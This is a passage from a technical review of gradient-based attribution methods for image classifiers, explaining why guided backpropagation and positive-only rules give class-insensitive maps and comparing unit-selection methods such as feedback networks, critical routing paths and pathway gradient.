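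## When masked backward signals stop depending on the class

A classifier gives one score per class, so a map explaining a photograph's "dog" score should usually differ from one explaining its "cat" score. Guided backpropagation often gives nearly the same map for both, and the running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network has a second output, f′ = p − h2 − 2h3. At the input (2, 1), the gradient is (−1, 5) for f and (0, 2) for f′. Guided backpropagation gives (2, 2) and (1, 1), which look identical as heatmaps once scaled to the same range. Both outputs have a positive weight on p and a negative weight on h2, so the sign rule passes only h1's signal in both cases.

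In this small network, an output with the opposite signs would get a different map, but in deep image classifiers the maps match for almost any pair of classes.

### Drawing the image from gates and switches

The gates and switches of a forward pass depend on the image but not on the output we choose to explain. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) measured how much information about the image the gates and switches contain. They trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's output along with the gates, the switches or both. The reconstruction error was 36 percent lower with switches alone than with gates alone, and 46 percent lower with both.

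They also compared eight ways of running a classifier backwards. At each ReLU, the backward pass could apply the forward gate, the sign rule that removes negative signals, both, or neither. At each max-pooling layer, it could send the signal to the recorded position of the maximum or to the centre of the window.

| Forward gate | Sign rule | Method | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Gradient | Fuzzy, without clear edges |
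| No | Yes | Deconvnet | Edges visible, little selection of the main object |
| Yes | Yes | Guided backpropagation | Sharpest edges, background suppressed |
| No | No | None | No clear edges |

The sign rule made the largest difference, followed by the gates. The pooling switches improved the pictures only slightly.

Mahendran and Vedaldi next kept the gates and switches from one photograph and started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all units. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially when the pass started deep in the network. They compare this to the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. If we keep each wave's position (its phase) but randomise its strength, the edges of the image are still recognisable. Gates and switches similarly record where units responded but not how strongly.

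This is a problem for the deconvnet's original purpose of showing what activates a particular unit. Zeiler and Fergus applied it to images that activate the unit strongly, so the resulting picture is likely to contain the pattern the unit detects even if the backward pass starts from a different unit.

Such maps can still find the main object. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to outline objects in 4,276 photographs and measured the overlap with hand-drawn outlines. With the AlexNet classifier, the overlap was 57 percent for the gradient and 56 for guided backpropagation, compared with 48 for the deconvnet and 46 for a fixed, centered blob. When a photograph has only one object, a map that highlights whatever is in the foreground looks like a good explanation of the correct class.

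### Why random weights can redraw the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why the sign rule has this effect. They start with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer of weights leading to the class scores. All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let y be a patch of the image, w a filter applied to it, and v the weight from the resulting unit to the class score.

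1. The unit's gate is open only if w · y is positive, so the filters that remain all lean towards the patch. Their components at right angles to y are positive as often as negative and cancel on average. The average remaining filter therefore points in the direction of y.
2. The backward pass multiplies each filter by its v and adds up the results. In the plain gradient, v is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the filters cancel on average and leave random noise.
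3. The sign rule removes the filters with a negative v. The remaining multipliers are all positive and unrelated to w, so the sum is roughly a positive constant times the direction of y.
4. Adding the results for all patches approximately redraws the image. The values of v matter only through their average, so every class gets the same picture.

A small network with perfectly balanced weights illustrates each step. It has eight filters, (±1, 0), (0, ±1) and (±1, ±1), and each filter has two units, one with v = 1 and one with v = −1. At the input (2, 1), the gates are open for (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

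- The gradient adds and subtracts each of these four filters, which gives (0, 0).
- Guided backpropagation only adds them, which gives (3, 1). This is close to the direction of the input, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.
- The deconvnet ignores the gates and adds all eight filters, which gives (0, 0).

For a second class with every v reversed, guided backpropagation again gives (3, 1). At the input (−1, 2), it gives (−1, 3) for both classes.

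The argument holds only with enough filters for the averages to converge, and more inputs per filter means more filters are needed. Local connections reduce the number of filters required by giving each one fewer inputs. A 3-by-3 filter on a colour image has 27 inputs, and Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand such filters are enough for an error below 0.1. A unit connected to a whole 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 inputs. In their experiments, guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture in a random convolutional network but only noise in a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

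The deconvnet recovers nothing in this setting because it lacks the gates that select filters in step 1. Max-pooling can partly replace them, because the largest activation in a pooling window is usually positive, so the switches mostly send the signal to units whose gates are open. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to the random network, the deconvnet produced a recognisable picture instead of noise. The switches still leave out units that have open gates but not the largest activation in their window, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

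The argument extends to deep random networks because the signals reaching the first layer still behave approximately like independent draws with mean zero. In a VGG16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced fine details of the image.

### From random to trained networks

Trained weights are not independent random draws, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network recovers only part of the image. First-layer filters typically learn to detect edges, so smooth patches activate few of them and are missing from the recovered image. Higher layers remove more patches. Which patches remain depends on the filters and the image, but not on the class.

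To explain why the fully connected layers don't then make the map depend on the class, they compare the weights of two randomly chosen units in the first such layer of VGG16. The two weight histograms are very similar, so they infer that the modified gradients of any two units in that layer are almost the same. This inference is weak because two units can have the same histogram even if their large weights are on different inputs.

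Their experiments are more convincing than this argument:

- **Different classes.** For 10,000 ImageNet images, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes in VGG16. The average distance between the maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, with both random and trained weights.
- **Adversarial images.** They changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, while the other two stayed almost the same.
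- **Partly trained networks.** They loaded trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Once the convolutional layers had trained weights, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map whether the fully connected layers were trained or random.

The first result conflicts with Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that gradient maps also barely depend on the starting unit. Nie and colleagues' finding is better supported because they measured distances over thousands of images, while Mahendran and Vedaldi compared a few pictures by eye. Both findings could be partly right if the gradient stays large in the same regions while its signs and fine details change, since these changes are hard to see in a fuzzy picture.

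Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This is accurate for random networks but too strong for trained ones. The patches that remain in the maps depend on what the convolutional layers have learned, and so does the final score. The maps can therefore indicate which parts of the image the network responds to, but not which of those parts matter for a given class.

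### Passing only positive contributions

Excitation Backprop, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced, also removes negative effects, but it does so at each weight instead of at each unit. It treats the backward pass as a random walk from the output towards the input:

1. Start at the unit for the class being explained.
2. Move to a unit in the layer below. The probability of choosing unit i is proportional to its activation times its weight, ai × wi, if the weight is positive, and zero if the weight is negative.
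3. At a ReLU or max-pooling layer, move to the single unit that produced the value.
4. Repeat down to the chosen layer. A unit's score is the probability that the walk passes through it.

In the running example, the walk from f must go to p, because h2 has a negative weight and h3 has an activation of zero. From p it goes to h1, and from there to x1 with probability 2/3 or x2 with probability 1/3. Multiplying these probabilities by the output, 3, gives scores of 2 and 1, which are the scores LRP produces when it divides relevance only among positive terms. The walk and this version of LRP use the same rule, as does deep Taylor decomposition, another attribution method.

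Inactive units get no score here, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that the maps did not separate classes well. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra.

### Why products of non-negative matrices forget the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explained this mathematically in *When Explanations Lie*. For a given image, the positive-only rule multiplies the backward signal by one matrix per layer, each with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. All columns of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single vector, so multiplying the matrix by any signal gives a multiple of that vector.

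Suppose every layer has two units and divides relevance in the same proportions. The first unit passes 60 percent of its relevance to the first unit below and 40 percent to the second. The second unit passes 30 percent to the first unit below and 70 percent to the second. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and class B starts with all its relevance on the second.

| Layers passed | Scores for class A | Scores for class B | Difference in the first score |
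|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.300, 0.700) | 0.300 |
| 2 | (0.480, 0.520) | (0.390, 0.610) | 0.090 |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) | 0.002 |

Each layer mixes the two starting points and shrinks the difference between them to 30 percent of its previous size. After ten layers, the difference is about 0.000006. The scores for both classes approach (0.429, 0.571), a pattern that depends on the lower layers and the image.

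The columns of the matrix nearest the input span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces positive mixtures of those columns, which lie inside the cone. The cone narrows with each layer until it is almost a line. Negative entries let signals leave the cone. For example, a matrix with columns (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.6) rotates and shrinks all signals equally, so two signals that start at right angles stay at right angles however often we apply it.

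Convolutional layers mix signals more slowly because each unit connects only to nearby positions. With 1-by-1 filters, signals at different positions never mix, so the signals converge separately at each position. The class can then still affect how strong the signal is in each region, but not the pattern of detail within the region.

To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back toward the input, and computed their cosine similarity at each layer. They used 200 images, with five random vectors for each. In VGG16 and ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for almost every modified backward rule they tested. In a network with only six layers, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999.

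They also compared maps for the correct class and a random class using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the rules that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

Sixt and colleagues found that two of the backward rules they tested, basic LRP and DeepLIFT, did not converge. The basic LRP rule equals the input times the gradient, and its matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT lets positive contributions become negative, and negative ones positive, at negative weights. When the researchers removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM also avoid the problem because they use ordinary gradients.

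Keeping some negative contributions does not always stop the backward signals from converging. One family of LRP rules multiplies the positive share by α and subtracts β times the negative share. The signals still converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1. Larger values prevented this but gave noisy maps.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, the deconvnet or RectGrad. Their masks depend on the backward signal itself, so a product of fixed matrices cannot describe them. The image recovery that Nie and colleagues described explains why these methods still converged in the experiments.

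Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most images in the standard datasets contain one object. They add that class-insensitive maps may be acceptable in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues changed the network instead of the class. In their main experiment, they replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and from its product with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same throughout.

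For integrated gradients and the input times the gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but that of the absolute scores stayed well above zero. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. Multiplying by the input puts the image's structure into the map, so a plot that hides the signs can look convincing even when the network is mostly random.

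In a second experiment, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. The gradient maps from these networks differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. The guided backpropagation maps differed too, but still gave positive scores to most of each handwritten digit. The researchers also found that guided backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

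Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in this study's code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. The maps do depend on the early layers, as Nie and colleagues also showed with partly trained networks. The bug does not affect the finding that the maps hardly depend on the late layers.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using such tests to rank methods. Their first objection is that noise scores very well. Two independent noise maps have almost no structural similarity, so a noisy method appears highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have this kind of noise.

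Their second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the forward signal intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no network built on top of them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the patch blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of units that feed another unit through random weights. If the groups are the same size and every activation in one is at least five times every activation in the other, their formula gives a chance of about 6 percent that the weaker group contributes at least as much as the stronger one, given that the stronger group's contribution is positive.

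Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. In ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the originals, so a map that stayed similar was partly correct.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but that a larger effect does not mean a better map. This is a good reason not to prefer the gradient merely because its maps change most. But their objections do not explain why two classes get the same map from one trained network, since that comparison does not change the weights. Changing the class therefore gives stronger evidence against guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule than randomising the weights does.

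The results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from the maps of a random network. This is consistent with the idea that trained layers determine which parts of the image guided backpropagation reproduces, but it does not show that the method can distinguish two classes that the same network recognises. In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still gave guided backpropagation as its example of a modified backward rule that fails such sanity checks.

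### Subtracting a map for the opposite class

If maps for different classes share a large common part, subtracting one from another may reveal what is specific to each. Zhang and colleagues do this by defining an opposite class, such as "non-elephant", which has the same last-layer weights as "elephant" but with the signs reversed. They pass both signals through the last layer, subtract the second from the first, and continue downwards with the difference. At the end, they set negative scores to zero.

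In the running example, f gives all its probability to h1. The opposite output has weights of −2, 3 and −5, so it gives all its probability to h2. The difference is 1 at h1 and −1 at h2. h1 passes 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2. h2 has a positive weight only from x1, so it passes its entire −1 to x1. The totals are −1/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2, and setting the negative score to zero leaves 0 and 1/3. The contrastive version therefore ranks x2 first, as does the input times the gradient, while the plain positive-only rule ranks x1 first.

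In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp found the same weakness in LRP. On three image classifiers, the maps for the three most likely classes were almost identical, and so was a map for ten randomly chosen classes. They tried two versions of the opposite class. The first divides the score equally among all other classes, and the second reverses the last layer's weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. With either version, the map for "zebra" highlighted only the zebra and the map for "elephant" only the elephant.

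Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of class dependence to the gates and switches, which determine which units can receive any relevance. But the plain gradient uses the same gates and switches, and its maps do change with the class. Sixt and colleagues also reject this explanation. The gates and switches limit where a signal can go, but the signals within those limits become alike because negative values are lost.

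Gu and colleagues also replaced a small patch at each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how much the activation for the correct class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

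Subtraction improved LRP in both networks, but only slightly in VGG16, where guided backpropagation did best. The test uses explanations of only the correct class, so a map that highlights the main object can score well without depending on the class.

Sixt and colleagues argue that subtraction does not fix the underlying problem, because the layers below it still multiply the signal by non-negative matrices. The difference between classes therefore keeps shrinking, and it affects the map only if enough of it remains at the input. They expect that adding more fully connected layers would make the contrastive maps insensitive to the class again. They found a similar limit in VGG16 when they used the basic LRP rule for the fully connected layers and a positive-leaning rule for the convolutional layers. Changing the class then changed the brightness of whole regions but not the details within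 them.

### Does RectGrad escape?

Kim and colleagues gave two reasons why the result by Nie and colleagues should not apply to RectGrad. First, RectGrad's mask depends on the product of activation and signal, which is not normally distributed. Second, its threshold varies from layer to layer.

Neither reason is sufficient, because the recovery argument does not need that product to be normally distributed. For random filters, the mask depends on w only through w · y, so filters that lean to opposite sides of the patch are equally likely to remain. Their components perpendicular to the patch still cancel, and the average remaining filter still points towards the patch. A different threshold in another layer does not change this, although a high threshold leaves fewer filters, which makes the average noisier and the picture sparser.

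*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves a more general version. It covers rules that drop terms from the backward signal in a way that increases the signal's product with the activations, including guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive-only rule. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, each rule's output approximates the input. The filters need not be normally distributed, as long as all directions are equally likely.

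Kim and colleagues also tested RectGrad on images they had altered slightly so that Inception V4 misclassified them. In some examples, RectGrad's maps changed greatly. In others they hardly changed, but neither did those of the other methods. They conclude that RectGrad is at least as class-sensitive as the methods they compared it with.

This test changes the image, the gates and the class together. With a threshold at the 98th percentile, small changes in activations can alter which few units pass, so the map can change for reasons unrelated to the class. Comparing two classes on the same unaltered image avoids this problem. Sixt and colleagues made that comparison for RectGrad at the same threshold and found nearly identical maps for the two classes. Their result is better evidence than a selection of adversarial images, so RectGrad probably shares the weakness of guided backpropagation.

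### Comparing paths instead of maps

*Playing the Network Backward*, from May 2026, uses a two-player game to describe, in terms of paths, what these methods lose. For the gradient, play starts at the output and moves down the network. It stops if it reaches an inactive unit. From an active unit, it moves to a random unit below, chosen with probability proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the other player. Turning the weights into probabilities divides them by the sum of their absolute values, so each step multiplies the path's value by that sum to compensate.

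In the running example, the weights at the output have sizes 2, 3 and 5. The path goes to p with probability 0.2, to h2 with probability 0.3, and to h3, where it stops, with probability 0.5. The multiplier is 10 for this step and 2 for the next.

| Path | Probability | Multiplier | Value | Player in turn at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, p, h1, x1 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | First |
| f, p, h1, x2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | First |
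| f, h2, x1 | 0.15 | 20 | 3 | Second |
| f, h2, x2 | 0.15 | 20 | 3 | First |

The last path crosses two negative weights, so the turn returns to the first player. Subtracting the second player's total from the first player's at each input gives the gradient, (−1, 5). A second game, in which the players' choices also depend on the activations, gives the LRP rules with α and β. Excitation Backprop is the special case with only one player, so no path crosses a negative weight.

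An attribution map adds up all the paths that end at each pixel. Two networks can therefore have the same map even if they use entirely different paths. For example, one network might connect x1 to the output only through one hidden unit, and another only through a second unit with the same weights. To detect such differences, the paper compares the path probabilities directly, using the Hellinger distance

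H(A, B) = √(1 − Σ √(PA × PB)),

where the sum runs over all paths, and PA and PB are a path's probabilities in the two networks. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no path. In the example with two hidden units, it is 1 although the maps are the same. The probabilities factorise by layer, so one backward pass computes the distance without listing every path.

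When the weights were randomised layer by layer from the output down, the distance rose sharply at the first randomised layer and then stayed near the level for a fully random network. Some maps changed much less. On a vision transformer, the map from the standard LRP rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, ignoring signs, when all the weights were random. Across images, the distance was almost unrelated to how similar the maps were, with correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

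These results show that part of the problem arises in the final step, which reduces the paths to one number per pixel. They do not make the maps more reliable, and the paper accepts that maps that change little under randomisation still fail the test. A large distance is also easy to obtain, because new weights in a single layer change the probability of nearly every path through it. The distance can show that two networks compute differently, but someone who sees only the heatmap still cannot tell which network produced it.

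## Selecting a subset of units for one prediction

Guided backpropagation and RectGrad determine during the backward pass which signals to block. Another approach first selects a subset of units that accounts for one prediction, then explains the smaller network that these units form. The result depends on how the units are selected and on what happens to the others.

### Forward and backward masks

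A forward mask sets chosen units to zero during the forward pass, so unlike a backward mask, it can change the prediction. In the running example at (2, 1), a forward mask on h2 removes the term −3h2 and raises the output from 3 to 6, while a backward mask on h2 leaves the output at 3. The two masks give the same map for h2 but different maps for h1.

| Mask | Output | Map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | (−1, 5) |
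| Backward mask on h2 | 3 | (2, 2) |
| Forward mask on h2 | 6 | (2, 2) |
| Backward mask on h1 | 3 | (−3, 3) |
| Forward mask on h1 | 1 | (−1, 3) |

When the forward mask sets h1 to zero, max-pooling selects h4, and the signal reaches x1 through h4. The backward mask keeps the original switch, which points to h1, so no signal gets through the window. The two kinds of mask therefore give different maps when the forward mask changes a later gate or switch.

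A backward mask also gives the exact gradient of the network with its masked units frozen at their current activations. If we freeze h2 at 1, the output near (2, 1) is 2(x1 + x2) − 3, which equals 3 at (2, 1) and has gradient (2, 2).

Masking an inactive unit in the forward pass changes nothing on the current input, but it can change the output when the input changes. Masking h3, for example, lowers the output at (2, 3) from 15 to 10. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, found a similar effect in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They searched in 20 steps for the slight change to an image that most increased an output, and used that change as an attribution map. Remove-and-retrain tests showed that the maps from the full network marked unimportant pixels. When the researchers removed the inactive units, about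 half of the total, before the search, the maps marked pixels that were important to the retrained networks. Removing these units stopped the search from raising the output by activating features that were not in the image.

### Feedback networks

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Look and Think Twice*, proposed a forward mask that depends on the class. They argue that ReLU gates and pooling switches let through whatever is prominent in the image, including background that is irrelevant or harmful to the classification. Their feedback network adds a second gate z to the output of every ReLU and sets these gates to favour one class.

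Let s(z) be the score of the target class when each activation is multiplied by its extra gate. The aim is a high score with few open gates:

maximise s(z) − λ Σ z, with every z equal to 0 or 1.

The constant λ is the price of an open gate. A large network has far too many combinations of gates to try, so Cao and colleagues let each z take any value between 0 and 1 and improve the gates gradually:

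1. Set every extra gate to 1, which leaves the network unchanged.
2. Run the network forward, then backward to get the derivative of the class score with respect to every gate.
3. Replace each z with z + α × (∂s/∂z − λ), where α = 0.1, and cut off values below 0 or above 1. In the highest layers, use only the sign of the derivative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 10 to 50 iterations.
5. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the image in the gated network, and use it as the map.

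Because a gate multiplies its unit's activation, the derivative in the first iteration is the unit's contribution score. In the running example, the derivatives are 6, −3, 0 and 0. With λ = 0.5, the gate of h1 stays at 1, while the gate of h2 drops by 0.35 per iteration and closes after three. The gates of h3 and h4 drop by 0.05 per iteration from the penalty alone and close after 20. The output rises to 6, and the map is (2, 2), the same as for guided backpropagation. If λ were above 6, the gate of h1 would also start to close.

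Cao, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Localization and Segmentation*, report that the 2015 version is noisier than their revised method, which fixes the ReLU gates and pooling switches after the first forward pass. The class score is then linear in the extra gates of any one layer, and equals Σ a × z × x, where x is a unit's activation, z is its extra gate and a is the weight of its paths to the output. The best choice for that layer opens the gates where a × x is positive and closes those where it is negative. Applying this rule once to each layer, from the top down, would pass the same signal as guided backpropagation, and so would have the same trouble distinguishing classes.

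### Locating objects with feedback

Cao and colleagues first compared maps on images that contain two objects, such as a dog and a cat or a zebra and an elephant. In their GoogLeNet examples, the plain gradient and the deconvnet highlighted both the dog and the cat whichever class was chosen, while the feedback maps mostly highlighted the object of the chosen class. They also used a picture of several animals, which two classifiers labelled "comic book". The feedback maps for "panda", "tiger" and three other animals each located the corresponding animal. These results suggest that the 2015 method is sensitive to the class, but they come from selected images judged by eye.

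Cao and colleagues' numerical test was object localisation on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they computed a map for the correct label, kept the area that held 95 percent of the map's total, and drew the tightest box around that area. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by more than half. Zhang and colleagues later ran the same test on the same classifier with Excitation Backprop, their positive-only random walk.

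| Method on GoogLeNet | Localisation error (%) |
|---|---|
| Gradient, as run by Cao and colleagues | 44.6 |
| Gradient, as run by Zhang and colleagues | 41.6 |
| Feedback | 38.8 |
| Excitation Backprop | 38.7 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 57.0 |

Feedback's lead over the gradient shrinks by about half with the second implementation of the gradient. Excitation Backprop did as well as feedback without repeated forward and backward passes, although its maps separate classes poorly. Its contrastive version separates them better but did much worse here, because it usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. Good boxes are therefore weak evidence that feedback selects the units for a particular class.

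Cao and colleagues also used the boxes to classify images a second time. They cropped the image around the box for each of the five most likely classes, classified each crop, and ranked the resulting 25 labels. The top label was wrong for 30.49 percent of images, down from 32.28 percent. For objects covering less than a fifth of the image, the error fell by almost 5 points. Some of this gain may come from extra detail, since the crops were taken from the full-resolution photograph.

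### Critical data routing paths

A feedback network changes the prediction on purpose. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, instead look for a small part of the network that preserves it. They place one gate on each channel, which gives about 4,000 gates in VGG16, compared with about 13 million in a feedback network. For each image, they choose the gates Λ to minimise

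L(p, q(Λ)) + γ Σ |Λ|.

Here p is the list of class probabilities from the full network and q(Λ) is the list from the gated one. The loss L is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two lists agree. The second term, weighted by γ = 0.05, pushes gates towards zero. Wang and colleagues start all gates at 1, run 30 steps of gradient descent, and keep the set of gate values with the lowest loss among those that leave the top class unchanged. The channels whose gates stay above zero form the critical path.

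The gates mask channels in the forward pass and rescale the ones they keep. A gate can exceed 1, up to a limit of 10, so that the remaining channels can compensate for the removed ones.

On ImageNet, the critical paths contained 13.5 percent of VGG16's channels on average. With only these channels, the correct class was among the five most likely for 88.5 percent of images, compared with 90.0 percent for the full network. Greedy pruning by the size of the weights or activations had to keep about 89 percent of the channels to leave the top class unchanged.

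In the original network, Wang and colleagues then switched off the 1 percent of critical channels with the largest gates, which was 0.13 percent of all channels. Accuracy fell by about 34 percentage points. This is good evidence that the largest gates mark channels the original network used, because switching off a channel that is already zero has no effect.

They also used the gates to compare images. Small adversarial changes to an image had little effect on its gates in the lower layers but made those in the higher layers resemble the gates of the class that the changed image imitated. In another test, human raters judged how well the gates grouped similar images of one class. They preferred critical paths in 38 percent of comparisons and feedback gates in 35 percent, a difference too small to favour either.

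### Why preserving the output is not enough

In the running example, a gate of 0.5 on h1 and zero elsewhere keeps the output at 3. So does a gate of 0.75 on h4 and zero elsewhere, although h4 lost the max pooling and added nothing to the original output. The penalty is lower for h1 here because its gate is smaller, but the objective does not depend on which units the original computation used.

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) make this objection for inactive units. Removing one unit can turn on another that was off, and the second can then produce the same output. For example, a three-unit network might have an active unit a that depends on the image and equals 3 for this one. It feeds u = ReLU(a) = 3 and v = ReLU(3 − 2a) = 0, and the output is u + v = 3. If we remove a, u becomes 0, v becomes 3, and the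 output is still 3. The smallest subset that preserves the output is therefore v alone, but v was inactive in the original computation, and without a it equals 3 for every image.

A pruning algorithm that deliberately looks for such subsets was written to show that this can happen in a real classifier. It repeatedly removes the active unit with the smallest absolute contribution score, leaving units that are currently off in place. The algorithm was run on VGG16 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10 percent of the units were left. About 69 percent of these had been inactive in the original network.

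This proves that the objective alone does not identify the units the network used, but the algorithm was designed to fail. When they tested the method of Wang and colleagues with all gates starting at 1, as in the original, only about 8 percent of the selected units had been inactive. With random starting gates, the selected units matched the active ones much less closely, so the routing method works partly because its search starts with all gates at 1. The low share of inactive units in the original setup, together with the ablation result, suggests that the method's paths mostly contain units the network used.

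Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that strongly activated each selected subset. For a photograph of figs, with 2 percent of the units left, the images from subsets chosen by contribution showed recognisable figs. The images from most pruned subsets looked something like noise, and the routing method with gates starting at 1 was again the exception.

### Pathway gradient

They instead select units by contribution, using either the absolute contribution score or an integrated version that averages the gradient as activations rise from zero, much like conductance. They rank all units in the network together and keep the top share, such as 10 percent. Both scores are zero for an inactive unit, so an inactive unit is not selected as long as enough other units have positive scores to fill that share.

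Unlike RectGrad, this ranking uses the unmodified gradient in every layer and keeps units with strongly negative contributions. If each method keeps up to half of the units in the running example, RectGrad keeps h1 and gives (2, 2), while ranking by absolute score keeps h1 and h2 and gives (−1, 5).

In 2019, Khakzar and colleagues applied such a ranking as a forward mask. They could remove about half of the units in each of their networks without changing the output, but removing 70 percent of the units in ResNet-50 changed it by 15 percent on average. The 2021 method, pathway gradient, keeps the output unchanged by freezing the unselected units at their original activations. This makes it a backward mask, and the map is the gradient of the partly frozen network.

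Khakzar and colleagues prove that this network is locally linear, meaning that it acts as one affine function throughout some ball around the input. The proof uses the distance from the input to the point where a gate would flip:

distance = |pre-activation| / length of the pre-activation's gradient.

The gates of frozen units cannot flip, so the radius of the ball is the smallest distance among the selected units. This radius is positive because every selected unit is active and so has a pre-activation above zero. In the full running example, the gates nearest to flipping at (2, 1) are those of h2 and h3. Their pre-activations are 1 and −1, and both gradients have length √2, so the distance for each is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

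The result is limited because the full network is also locally affine at typical inputs. Freezing units removes their boundaries and may enlarge the ball, but the proof shows only that the ball's radius is not zero and gives no reason to expect a better map.

The evidence for pathway gradient is therefore experimental. The table shows the area under the curve for two tests. One is remove-and-retrain, and the other removes the lowest-scoring pixels first and measures how much the original network's output changes. Lower is better in both. Khakzar and colleagues also tried smoothing their maps to fill in gaps between pixels.

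| Method | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, bird photographs | Lowest first, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.702 | 0.243 | 0.044 |
| Input × gradient | 0.723 | 0.242 | 0.043 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient, contribution score | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated score | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
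| Integrated score, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

The mask made a large difference compared with the plain gradient. The two ways of scoring units gave similar results, so the extra 50 steps for the integrated score had little benefit. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that scoring units works better than scoring pixels because each unit responds to a group of related pixels. Removing one pixel from an object rarely affects the prediction, even if the object as a whole is important to it.

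Pathway gradient did better than Grad-CAM only after the maps were smoothed. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the gain probably comes from the test itself. Khakzar and colleagues had already noticed in 2019 that grainy maps leave parts of an object visible to the retrained network, while smooth maps cover it completely. The main advantage of pathway gradient over Grad-CAM is finer detail.

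### Pathwise explanation

Instead of selecting units one at a time, we can divide the output among the paths that run through them. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, start by multiplying out the network's affine function. For a network with two hidden layers, this gives

f(x) = Σ cj × wji × (ui · x + bi) × gi × gj + terms for the later biases.

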